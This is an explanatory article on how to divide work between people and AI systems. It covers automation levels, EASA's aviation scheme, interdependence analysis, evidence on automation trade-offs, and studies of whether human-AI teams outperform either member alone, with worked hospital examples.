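# Human-machine teams: when AI should assist, be supervised by or replace people, and how to keep the arrangement safe

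## Ways to divide work between people and machines

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines working on the same task. The machine may be an autopilot, a program that reads medical images, a driverless car or an AI agent that writes and runs software. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have asked since the middle of the twentieth century which parts of a job should go to the machine and who should watch it. Machine learning has widened the question because systems that learn from examples can take over analysis and choices that no engineer could write out as rules. However, their makers cannot list in advance everything these systems will do. Anyone who deploys such a system has to choose an arrangement, meaning a stated division of tasks, authority and checking between people and the machine.

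### One X-ray under three arrangements

Under **assistance**, the machine advises and a person decides and acts. For example, a hospital program that examines chest X-rays for signs of disease outlines a suspicious patch. A radiologist then looks at the whole X-ray, forms her own judgement and writes the report. She doesn't need to be able to stop the program, because nothing happens until she acts.

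Under **supervised automation**, the machine acts, and a person monitors it, approves its actions or can stop it. Here the program writes the report itself. A *human in the loop* must approve each action, so no report leaves the department until the radiologist approves it. A *human on the loop* watches and can intervene, so reports go out automatically after ten minutes unless the radiologist, who is watching the queue, holds one back. If a colleague calls her away, reports pile up in the first arrangement but keep going out unread in the second.

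Under **replacement**, the machine does the task with no person checking each case or ready to take over at once. For example, the program might report every image it scores as normal without a radiologist seeing it. The hospital still chooses which scores count as normal, may audit a sample each month and can switch the program off. But switching it off doesn't correct reports that have already reached patients' doctors.

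A person with the right to stop a machine also needs the means to do so. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military AI, cites a NATO working group's list of what a person needs for meaningful control: freedom to choose, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. A radiologist with four seconds for each report is nominally in the loop but doesn't have enough time for meaningful control. People can also exercise control well before a machine acts. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as the National Academies describe it, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That can mean that people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon but don't control it in real time.

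### Levels and stages of automation

Three arrangements are a coarse division. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of underwater robots, set out ten levels. Most later authors use a shortened version of their table:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
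4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Levels 2 to 4 are forms of assistance. Level 5 puts a human in the loop, and level 6 puts one on the loop. Level 7 still allows supervision if someone can undo the action, for instance by recalling a report. From level 8 up, a person learns of an action only if they ask or the machine decides to report it. This is close to replacement unless someone asks regularly.

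Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the common idea that a system was either automated or not. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, notes the complaint that the levels gave no guidance on how to use them in design, and adds that the original paper was never meant to give any. Designers used the levels as a guide anyway, but Jamieson and Skraaning call the predictive value of such models questionable and doubt that the frameworks help people design or operate highly automated systems. The X-ray program shows why their doubt is reasonable. The hospital can tell from the program's place at level 6 that a veto exists, but not whether ten minutes is long enough to use it or whether the radiologist will notice a report that needs one.

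A single number also hides which part of the work the machine does. Fitts's list of 1951 had already sorted abilities into those where people do better and those where machines do, and in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens sorted the work itself into four stages:

- **Acquiring information**: sensing and recording the input.
- **Analysing it**: holding the data in memory and drawing inferences from it.
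- **Choosing an action**: selecting among alternatives.
- **Carrying it out**: executing the choice.

Each stage can have its own level of automation. When the hospital's program assists the radiologist, it is highly automated at the analysis stage and not at all at the last stage, since the radiologist writes and sends the report. Cockpit examples from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) combine the levels differently. A system that proposes a radio frequency does the analysis and leaves the pilot to accept or amend the entry. An assistant that configures the aircraft for landing after the pilot has decided on the approach has a low level of automation for choosing an action and a high level for carrying it out.

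Such uneven profiles make sense partly because machine ability differs from stage to stage. A program may find a faint shadow on an image but have no access to the patient's history, which the choice of treatment depends on. Errors also tend to do more harm towards the last stage, because a person can still correct a wrong analysis before anyone acts on it. Still, combining high automation of analysis with low automation of choice is less cautious than these reasons suggest, since the person chooses on the basis of what the machine has found. The National Academies conclude that people do not judge an AI system's recommendations independently, because the system's accuracy directly affects their own decisions. The best-known form of this problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or miss what it failed to report.

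### Situation awareness, workload and operating domain

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a pilot has it when they see the airspeed falling, understand that the engines are at idle, and expect the aircraft to stall within seconds. Reading the airspeed without understanding what it means is not enough.

Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. An air traffic controller with four aircraft on the screen can answer a colleague's question, but one with fifteen aircraft and a thunderstorm across the approach may miss a call while answering. Automation does not always lower workload. The National Academies list several difficulties for people who monitor complex automation, including high workload when they try to interact with it and poor situation awareness when they have to step in.

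The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a machine has been designed and shown to work. For an X-ray program, it might cover adults standing in front of a fixed X-ray machine, but not children or patients lying in intensive care. EASA, which calls it the "operational domain", adds that the limits can depend on one another. A landing system might tolerate a strong crosswind on a dry runway but only a light one on a wet runway, so separate limits for wind and water would misdescribe its domain.

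### EASA's levels for aviation

Aviation has an official scheme that draws on both the levels and the stages. In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which offers guidance in preparation for later rules. It divides AI systems into assistance to humans (Level 1), human-AI teaming (Level 2) and advanced automation (Level 3), and splits each level in two. The divisions are based on authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval.

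| Level | What the AI system does | Authority of the person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Supports the gathering or analysis of information | Full | Sorting or predicting information for the user |
| 1B, assistance | Supports a decision | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides and acts under the person's direction | Full | Continuing an automatic landing unless the pilot overrides it |
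| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a single pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; a person can override it for safety | Limited, upon an alert | Drones whose operator ends one flight after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None | None given |

Level 1 corresponds to assistance, Level 2 to supervised automation and Level 3B to replacement. Level 3A is harder to classify because the drone operator can stop a flight, which puts a person on the loop, but she acts in response to an alert. If the alert never comes, she may have no reason to look, and the flight continues as if nobody were supervising it.

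Levels 2A (cooperation) and 2B (collaboration) differ in how tasks are divided during the flight. In cooperation, the designers fix the division beforehand and the machine helps the pilot work towards the pilot's own goal. In collaboration, the pilot and the machine share a goal and an understanding of the situation, and can redistribute tasks as they go, though each task belongs to only one of them at a time. In EASA's example of a descent, the machine manages speed, including throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone.

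An EASA level stays fixed during operation, unlike the levels of Sheridan and Verplank. It reflects the most the system can do, and an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. A system that mostly offers suggestions but can also land the aircraft is classified by its ability to land. A system that shows the pilot only some of the possible options still counts as 1B, even though the pilot cannot choose the options it leaves out.

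The same gap exists at Level 1A. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a language-model tool that proposes hazards to safety analysts based on past incident reports. Its developers class it as 1A because an expert reviews every output before it enters a document that matters for certification. This review can remove bad scenarios but cannot by itself supply those the tool left out.

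EASA is changing its wording in Proposed Issue 03, a draft it published on 3 June 2026 and opened for comment until 12 August. In the announcement, EASA (2026) calls Level 1 "human augmentation/assistance" and Level 2 "human-AI cooperation and collaboration", which Issue 02 had headed "human-AI teaming". Level 3 is still called "advanced automation", and in the draft EASA explores it for operations in which the person is remote or absent. In a paper prepared for a September conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) adds a fourth level, Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information with no direct user contact and no link to a decision. EASA also warns in that paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

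*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports two further changes. The draft reserves the phrase "human-AI teaming" for Level 2B, and for Level 3 it introduces "delegated oversight", in which an independent technical system does the monitoring in place of a person. None of this is binding yet, though EASA is also proposing rules. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each domain.

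The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of the scheme. According to Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, the association accepts AI that supports analysis but insists that people remain "the sole decision-making authority". Given the technology's present maturity, it also cautions against rules that could be read as granting a machine operational authority. Read literally, that position allows Level 1 and rules out 2B.

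### Teammate or tool

The objection stems from an older dispute over whether to call a machine a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that the word suggests more than designers can deliver and may mislead and disappoint users. He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person stays in control. He also rejects the assumption, which he finds in the ten levels, that more automation must mean less human control. He wants designers to aim for a high degree of both.

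The National Academies considered this argument and kept the word. Its committee defined the members of a team as depending on one another to achieve a common goal. A soldier relies on a gun, a helmet and a map, but they have no tasks of their own to coordinate with his. An AI system can have such tasks, and the committee argued that the need for coordination grows as the machine becomes more capable. It conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being good teammates, but thought that describing a good teammate would give engineers a useful standard to work towards. It answered the objection that only humans can be team members by pointing out that the military has long worked with birds and other animals.

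The reply about animals settles a point of definition, but it is a weaker answer to Shneiderman's main worry, which is about what people will expect of a machine called a teammate. A handler learns what a dog cannot do by training with it before relying on it, whereas someone who meets an AI "teammate" for the first time will base their expectations mostly on the word.

The two sides disagree less about authority than their terms suggest. The committee says that the human should generally have authority over the AI system, for ethical and practical reasons, and denies that "team" implies equal responsibility or power. The two sides disagree more about what designers should build. In the team view, the machine and the person should exchange information. The National Academies cite NASA work with three requirements: two-way communication about goals and reasons, transparency about what the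 automation is doing and why, and an interface that lets the operator reassign tasks during the work. In EASA's descent example, a machine built this way might detect that the pilot is busy with a radio call and offer to take over the trim as well.

If the machine were designed as a tool, the pilot would hand over the trim with a switch, the display would show the setting, and nothing would change until the pilot moved the switch back. Designers would focus on controls, previews and ways to undo an action. But the pilot would have to delegate at the busiest moment. The team design spares the pilot that work, but the division of tasks can then change without the pilot noticing. Which risk is worse depends on how fast the work changes and how reliably the machine can signal a transfer.

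The phrase "human-AI team" covers very different arrangements, so research on such teams does not settle how to divide work between people and machines. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) read 252 papers that used the phrase and discarded 111 because they described only the performance of a system that included people and AI, and not how it was set up. The 53 experimental papers that remained after further screening fell into five types of team, from an "AI assistant" to groups in which people and AI work more as equals. In one paper they discuss, a person and an AI check faces at the door of a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI fly a photographic reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings about one type apply to another.

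## Matching the arrangement to the task

Designers often have to choose an arrangement before anyone has measured how well it works. The oldest method is to compare the abilities of people and machines and give each the jobs it does better. In later methods, designers examine how the two would depend on each other and what would happen if either made a mistake.

### Fitts's list and its critics

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that included a list comparing the abilities of people and machines. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine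 tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once.

Engineers later nicknamed Fitts's list the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes it as part of a wider programme in which Fitts relied on training, design and automation to make people perform more reliably. Some entries are now out of date, because machines store far more than any person can and programs trained on images recognise many patterns that once needed a specialist.

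Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that no list of who does what can work, because automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. This is the main objection to the list, and updating the entries would not answer it. An analyst who uses the list assumes that giving one task to a machine leaves the rest of the job unchanged, but machines often create new work. The National Academies note that the drones rescuers used to search a collapsed apartment building in Surfside, Florida, in 2021 required manual processing after each flight.

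Nobody should give a machine a task it cannot do, but Dekker and Woods think the more pressing question is how to make people and machines "get along together". Answering it requires looking more closely at the work.

### Interdependence analysis

*Coactive Design* (Matthew Johnson and colleagues, 2014) presents a way to do this when designing robots that work with people. Its interdependence analysis splits a task into subtasks. For each subtask, the analyst picks one team member as the performer and grades whether it can do everything, can do everything but not with complete reliability, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do the subtask. The analyst then grades the other member as a helper, whose assistance may be impossible, may make the work faster or more reliable, or may be essential. The analyst then swaps their roles and grades them again.

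Wherever help is useful, the analyst writes down what each team member must be able to observe, predict and direct. Observing means seeing the other's state and the relevant facts about the task. Predicting means knowing what the other will do soon enough to plan around it. Directing means changing what the other does, by a command, a limit or a warning.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI program to propose doses of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for adults in intensive care whose pressure has fallen dangerously because of an infection. A pump feeds the drug into a vein continuously. At present doctors set a target pressure and nurses adjust the pump to hold it. A simplified analysis of this invented program might look like this:

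| Subtask | Program alone | Clinician alone | What they need from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure blood pressure | Yes, but may use a faulty reading | Yes, but not every second | Observe: which readings the program used. Direct: a way to reject one |
| Forecast the effect of a dose | Yes, for patients like those in its training data | Roughly | Predict: the expected pressure and its uncertainty |
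| Choose a target and a dose | Can propose a dose but needs a target | Yes | Observe: the diagnosis and other drugs. Direct: a target and an upper limit |
| Change the pump rate | Yes, if connected | Yes | Predict: notice of the next change. Direct: a stop button |
| Spot harm to the patient | Only what the sensors detect | Yes, at the bedside | Observe: the actual pump rate. Direct: a way for the program to call for help |

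Fitts's method would give the first subtask to the program, which measures pressure more often than a nurse can. But if someone raises the bed and leaves the pressure sensor where it was, the readings are too high, and the program may propose too little of the drug. A nurse at the bedside can see the misplaced sensor, but she can help only if the display shows which reading the program used and lets her reject it.

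The table shows who can do each subtask but not who is allowed to. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) treats these as separate choices in its framework for research teams. In that framework, an AI "critic" may find a problem without having the authority to stop the work. Similarly, a nurse might see a wrong dose but need a doctor's permission to override it.

Good entries in every row would not guarantee good results either. The National Academies committee judged that a human-AI team can outperform its members working alone only if people have meaningful control of the system, trust it appropriately and can make accurate decisions from its input. A designer can plan for control on paper, but has to measure the team's performance against each member's to find out whether the decisions are accurate.

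### Questions that decide between arrangements

Some tasks should not involve a machine at all. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026), a conceptual paper without data, gives the example of a senior clinician discussing irreversible options with a cancer patient and the family. That conversation is valuable partly because a person takes responsibility for it. Jadad puts high-frequency trading at the other extreme, where people react too slowly to take part in each decision.

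Most tasks fall between these extremes, and five questions help to place them:

| Question | Favours assistance | Favours supervised automation | Favours replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon must someone or something act? | There is time for a person to decide | Too soon for a person to decide, but not to intervene | Too soon for a person to intervene |
| Can a person notice an error in time? | Only by examining the case before anyone acts | Yes, while the machine is acting | No, but automatic checks can, or the error does little harm |
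| Can anyone undo it? | No | Yes, if someone catches it promptly | Yes, or there is little to undo |
| How bad is it? | Severe | Severe only if it continues | Slight |
| Do conditions stay inside the operating domain? | They often leave it | They sometimes leave it, with warning | They stay inside it, or the machine can reach a safe fallback state |

A supervisor can prevent harm only if she can notice, understand and correct an error before it does damage. Suppose she checks a screen every five minutes, and needs one minute to understand a problem and half a minute to fix it. In the worst case, she corrects an error six and a half minutes after it occurs. If the damage starts after four minutes, her supervision doesn't make the arrangement safe. An alarm might, because she would notice the error sooner.

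People can delegate an action more freely if it can be undone. Zheng and colleagues suggest broad delegation for routine, reversible actions and stronger authorisation for those that are costly, risky or hard to reverse. The severity of possible errors affects how much weight to give the other answers. An email sorter can misfile many messages before anyone minds, whereas one fatal error in a thousand cases would rule out most medical devices. Frequency also matters, because a small error in every tenth case can do more total harm than a larger one that rarely occurs.

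The answers can conflict. A network under attack may need a response within seconds, which favours letting the machine act, but a wrong response could destroy a company's data. Dividing the action often resolves the conflict. The security program could disconnect a suspicious laptop at once, since a technician can reconnect it, but wait for approval before deleting anything. Where the action can't be divided, people have to limit beforehand what the machine may do, or accept a slower response.

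### When automation fails

Automation may weaken a person's ability to intervene, which the questions above take as given. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. They compare this to felling trees, where taller ones fall harder. The main statistical support for this trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Linda Onnasch, of 18 experiments. In that analysis, a system had a higher degree of automation if it worked at a higher level or took over later stages of the task, such as choosing an action.

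For each experiment, the team ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result. It then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures the agreement between two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order). Routine performance tended to improve as automation increased (average tau +0.51 across 16 studies), but performance tended to worsen when people had to return to manual work after the automation broke down (−0.34 across nine studies). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29), although two of the 11 studies that measured it found the reverse. People reported a somewhat lower workload with more automation.

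The trade-off was steepest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six studies that compared these two kinds of system, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a return to manual work. Only two of the six appear to have measured the return to manual work, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. It is still plausible, as proposed, that people keep track of the situation when they choose each action themselves and lose that habit when the machine chooses for them. The meta-analysis found no medium degree of automation that gave the benefits without the loss.

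Participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, which was one reason to test the prediction on professionals. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with eight licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures both manually and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, but the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

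Other control-room studies gave Jamieson and Skraaning further reasons for doubt. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) re-analysed an experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on how well operators handled failures, their awareness or their workload. In another study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators, who had to step in when systems failed, did not show the expected decline. Jamieson and Skraaning also tried to rank six plant scenarios by how automated they were, but they could produce almost any ranking by changing whether they counted automatic actions, timed them or subtracted manual work. The amount of automation may therefore not be a single quantity in a plant where dozens of automatic devices run at once.

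Wickens and colleagues object that in the 2020 experiment a valve in the plant failed to close while the procedure system kept working. This may be the most important difference from the earlier experiments, because a working aid could well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. Real plants have stuck valves, so the result is useful, but it doesn't show how a crew would cope if the procedure system left out a step or went blank.

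The people and the work also differed. Licensed operators know their plant and can catch each other's omissions, while most of the laboratory participants were new to the task. Following a procedure also keeps operators involved at each step, and the crews had no competing task.

Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. With only eight crews, the experiment could have missed a real loss of performance. Its test of situation awareness asked operators how important plant parameters were, and Wickens and colleagues reply that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Operators also rated it harder to stay in touch with the work as automation increased, which fits the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings less weight because the performance measures showed no such effect.

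Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the trade-off holds in complex workplaces is still an open question, so designers cannot assume that experienced staff will avoid it. If a plan depends on a person taking over when a machine fails, the safer default is for that person to keep choosing some of the actions, unless tests with the actual staff show that they can take over without this practice.

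### Completing the drug-dose case

The hospital does not need to let its program control the pump for the sake of speed. Noradrenaline changes blood pressure within a minute or two, but nurses already adjust the dose by hand, and most of the program's proposals can wait until someone has read them.

Many errors would also show up quickly. Suppose an alarm sounds 30 seconds after the pressure leaves its target range. A nurse takes two minutes to reach the bed and work out what is wrong, then 30 seconds to correct the pump. That total of three minutes is probably fast enough for a small overdose, because the drug's effect fades soon after the pump slows. It may be too long if the program has cut off the drug to a patient who depends on it. Poor blood flow to the fingers or the gut is harder to catch, since it can develop over hours without setting off a pressure alarm.

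The worst errors could kill the patient or cause permanent organ damage, and conditions can leave the operating domain without warning. If a patient with an infection starts to bleed internally, blood pressure falls and the program may propose more noradrenaline when the patient needs blood, because the pressure reading alone doesn't show why the pressure fell.

The answers lead to different arrangements for different actions. Starting the drug or making a large change calls for assistance, in which the program proposes and a doctor decides. Small adjustments could suit supervised automation if a doctor sets the target and the upper limit, the program cannot exceed that limit, and a nurse is close enough to respond to an alarm. The program should not replace people in any of this work, because a patient's condition may move outside the operating domain in ways that no sensor detects.

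The right arrangement could be different for another drug, such as insulin. Too much insulin lowers blood sugar too far, and a sedated patient cannot report feeling unwell. If nurses test blood sugar once an hour, a person supervising the program has nothing to watch between tests, so someone should approve each change of dose. A reliable continuous sensor would make supervised automation easier to defend, even with the same program.

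Even the assistance part of the noradrenaline plan goes beyond analysis into choice, because a program that proposes a single dose has already chosen one for the doctor to accept or reject. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that decision aids often automate people's decisions unintentionally and risk turning them into passive supervisors. The hospital could instead show the predicted blood pressure at several doses and let the doctor choose. Or it could ask the doctor to choose a dose before seeing the program's, which takes longer but keeps the doctor in practice.

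To have meaningful control over these doses, a doctor would also need to be able to inspect the evidence and any objections, request further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. Zheng and colleagues set these conditions for any human approval. A doctor who approves doses by telephone at three in the morning would therefore need to see the readings behind the proposal and be able to ask the nurse to check the sensor.

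The hospital should then repeat the interdependence analysis for the job nurses will have once the program is running. They will spend less time adjusting pumps and more time checking sensors and answering alarms, the kind of change Dekker and Woods described. New nurses may never learn to adjust the drug by hand. If so, the table's "yes" for a clinician changing the pump rate alone would no longer be true of the night shift, and the hospital could not count on those nurses to take over when the program went offline.

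## When a person and an AI together beat either alone

A person and an AI show **augmentation** when together they do better than the person alone, and **synergy** when together they do better than either alone. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 fractures on her own, an AI finds 90, and the radiologist using the AI finds 87. The AI has augmented her work, but there is no synergy, and the hospital would find more fractures by using the AI alone.

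Augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone, is still worth having when law, ethics or safety rules out replacing the person. But it doesn't show that keeping a person involved makes the results more accurate, because for that the team would have to be more accurate than the AI alone.

### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each paper had to be in English and report an original experiment that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to calculate how much the scores varied. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes because many tested several kinds of help or measured performance in several ways.

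The review expresses each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), so there was augmentation. There was no synergy, because they did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

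Results differed by a statistically significant amount between two kinds of task. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better party alone (−0.27, interval −0.44 to −0.10). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (+0.19, interval −0.09 to 0.48), but it was not statistically significant and was based on only 34 effect sizes.

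Who was stronger alone made a larger difference. When the person was stronger, the combination beat both (+0.46, interval 0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54, interval −0.71 to −0.37). One group of researchers tested both situations with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but their review did not test this.

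The averages are weak evidence about any one workplace, because results varied widely between experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the review is mostly about assistance. Most of the AI tested also predates the language models now in use.

The same team has since studied generative AI, the newer kind that produces text, images or code. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the experiments, and by late October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The pattern was the same, with augmentation of +0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61) and synergy of −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18).

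The synergy figure is based on less evidence than the augmentation figure, because only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. It shrank to −0.20 but stayed negative when the researchers left out eight outlying experiments. The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The AI agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second agent disagreed with 17% of the decisions about which papers to include, mostly because it could not open the full text.

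### The arithmetic of reviewing

A simple calculation shows why a competent reviewer can make a good machine worse. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. The reviewer keeps its right answers with probability *c* and corrects its wrong ones with probability *o*. The team ends up right in two ways: the AI was right and the reviewer left the answer alone, or the AI was wrong and the reviewer fixed it. So:

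team accuracy = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*o*

Subtracting the AI's accuracy, *a*, from the team's accuracy gives the reviewer's contribution, (1 − *a*)*o* − *a*(1 − *c*). The team beats the AI only if (1 − *a*)*o*, the share of cases in which the reviewer corrects the AI's mistake, exceeds *a*(1 − *c*), the share in which she changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer keeps 95% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 30 of the 100 errors but changes 45 of the 900 right answers to wrong ones. The team is therefore right 88.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. She would have to correct more than 45% of the errors for the team to do better than the AI.

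That threshold rises steeply as the AI improves. For a reviewer who spoils 5% of right answers, it is about 14% when the AI is 73% accurate and 95% when the AI is 95% accurate. Once the AI is more than about 95.2% accurate, she lowers accuracy even if she corrects every error. This may explain part of the gap between the bird and hotel results without invoking psychology, because a person weaker than the AI has fewer errors to correct relative to the right answers she might spoil.

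Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive an equivalent condition, and add that for synergy the team must also beat the person's own first answers. They apply it to seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Their counts make it possible to calculate *a*, *c* and *o* for each:

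| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone (*a*) | Right answers kept (*c*) | Wrong answers corrected (*o*) | *o* needed to match the AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Heart traces | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Bleeding in the gut | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
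| Spinal fractures | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The last three sets are the only ones that show synergy and the only ones in which the clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI, which fits the 2024 review. The spinal result is the largest gain but the least certain, since it comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images. Five of the seven sets, including all four without synergy, used a simulated AI.

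Counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that, in the four studies without synergy, the main loss came from clinicians ignoring good advice. Clinicians finished with a wrong answer 1,413 times when the AI had been right, and in 1,339 of those cases they had been wrong at first and kept their own answer. Clinicians abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's advice only 169 times. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the advice may have made them more reluctant to change it. Campagner and colleagues interpret the failures differently, as a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

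### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Accuracy counts every error equally, so it can be a misleading measure of a reviewer. Suppose that in the 1,000 cases above, 100 patients have a disease, and the AI misses 20 of them and raises 80 false alarms. The reviewer's 30 corrections are 15 missed patients she finds and 15 false alarms she clears. She also changes 45 right answers to wrong ones, dismissing 3 real findings and sending 42 healthy patients for tests.

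| | Missed patients | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| AI with reviewer | 8 | 107 | 115 |

The team misses 12 fewer patients but raises 27 more false alarms, so it makes more errors overall. It is still the better choice if a miss does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a false alarm (27 ÷ 12). That is easy to believe for a cancer that doctors can cure only at an early stage.

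A reviewer can also improve accuracy but make outcomes worse if some errors do more harm than others. If she cleared 60 of the 80 false alarms but dismissed 10 real findings, total errors would fall from 100 to 50, while missed patients would rise from 20 to 30. The hospital would be worse off if a miss did more than six times the harm of a false alarm.

Vaccaro and colleagues similarly concede in their 2024 review that where rare errors have very serious consequences, it may be right to involve people even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided that people reduce those errors. A hospital therefore needs separate values of *c* and *o* for patients with and without the disease.

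### How radiologists weigh advice

The best evidence on how experts combine their judgement with a machine's comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a revision of a 2023 working paper. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked in four ways: with the X-ray alone, with an AI program's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The program used only the X-ray. Most of the abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

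The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its advice moved their estimates about 18% closer to its own, but on average it did not make them more accurate, and they took about 4% longer to read each case. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists could use information that the program lacked.

Accuracy did not change on average because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The advice helped when the program gave a disease a very low probability, and did harm when the probability was intermediate. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that a patient was healthy. Someone who weighed evidence perfectly would never do worse, on average, for having more of it.

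To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update their beliefs. It uses odds, the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log of final odds = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log of the radiologist's own odds)

An ideal reasoner would have *b* = *d* = 1 and count only what the AI adds to what she has already seen. The radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own (*b* less than *d*), which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

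To see how the mistakes combine, suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks disease is as likely as not, so her odds are 1 to 1. The program's output, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by 4. But the program is responding largely to the same shadow, so its output should multiply her odds by only 1.5, giving a probability of 60%. If she treats the output as independent evidence but gives it half weight, she multiplies her odds by 2 (the square root of 4) and arrives at 67%, which is too high even though she underweighted the program.

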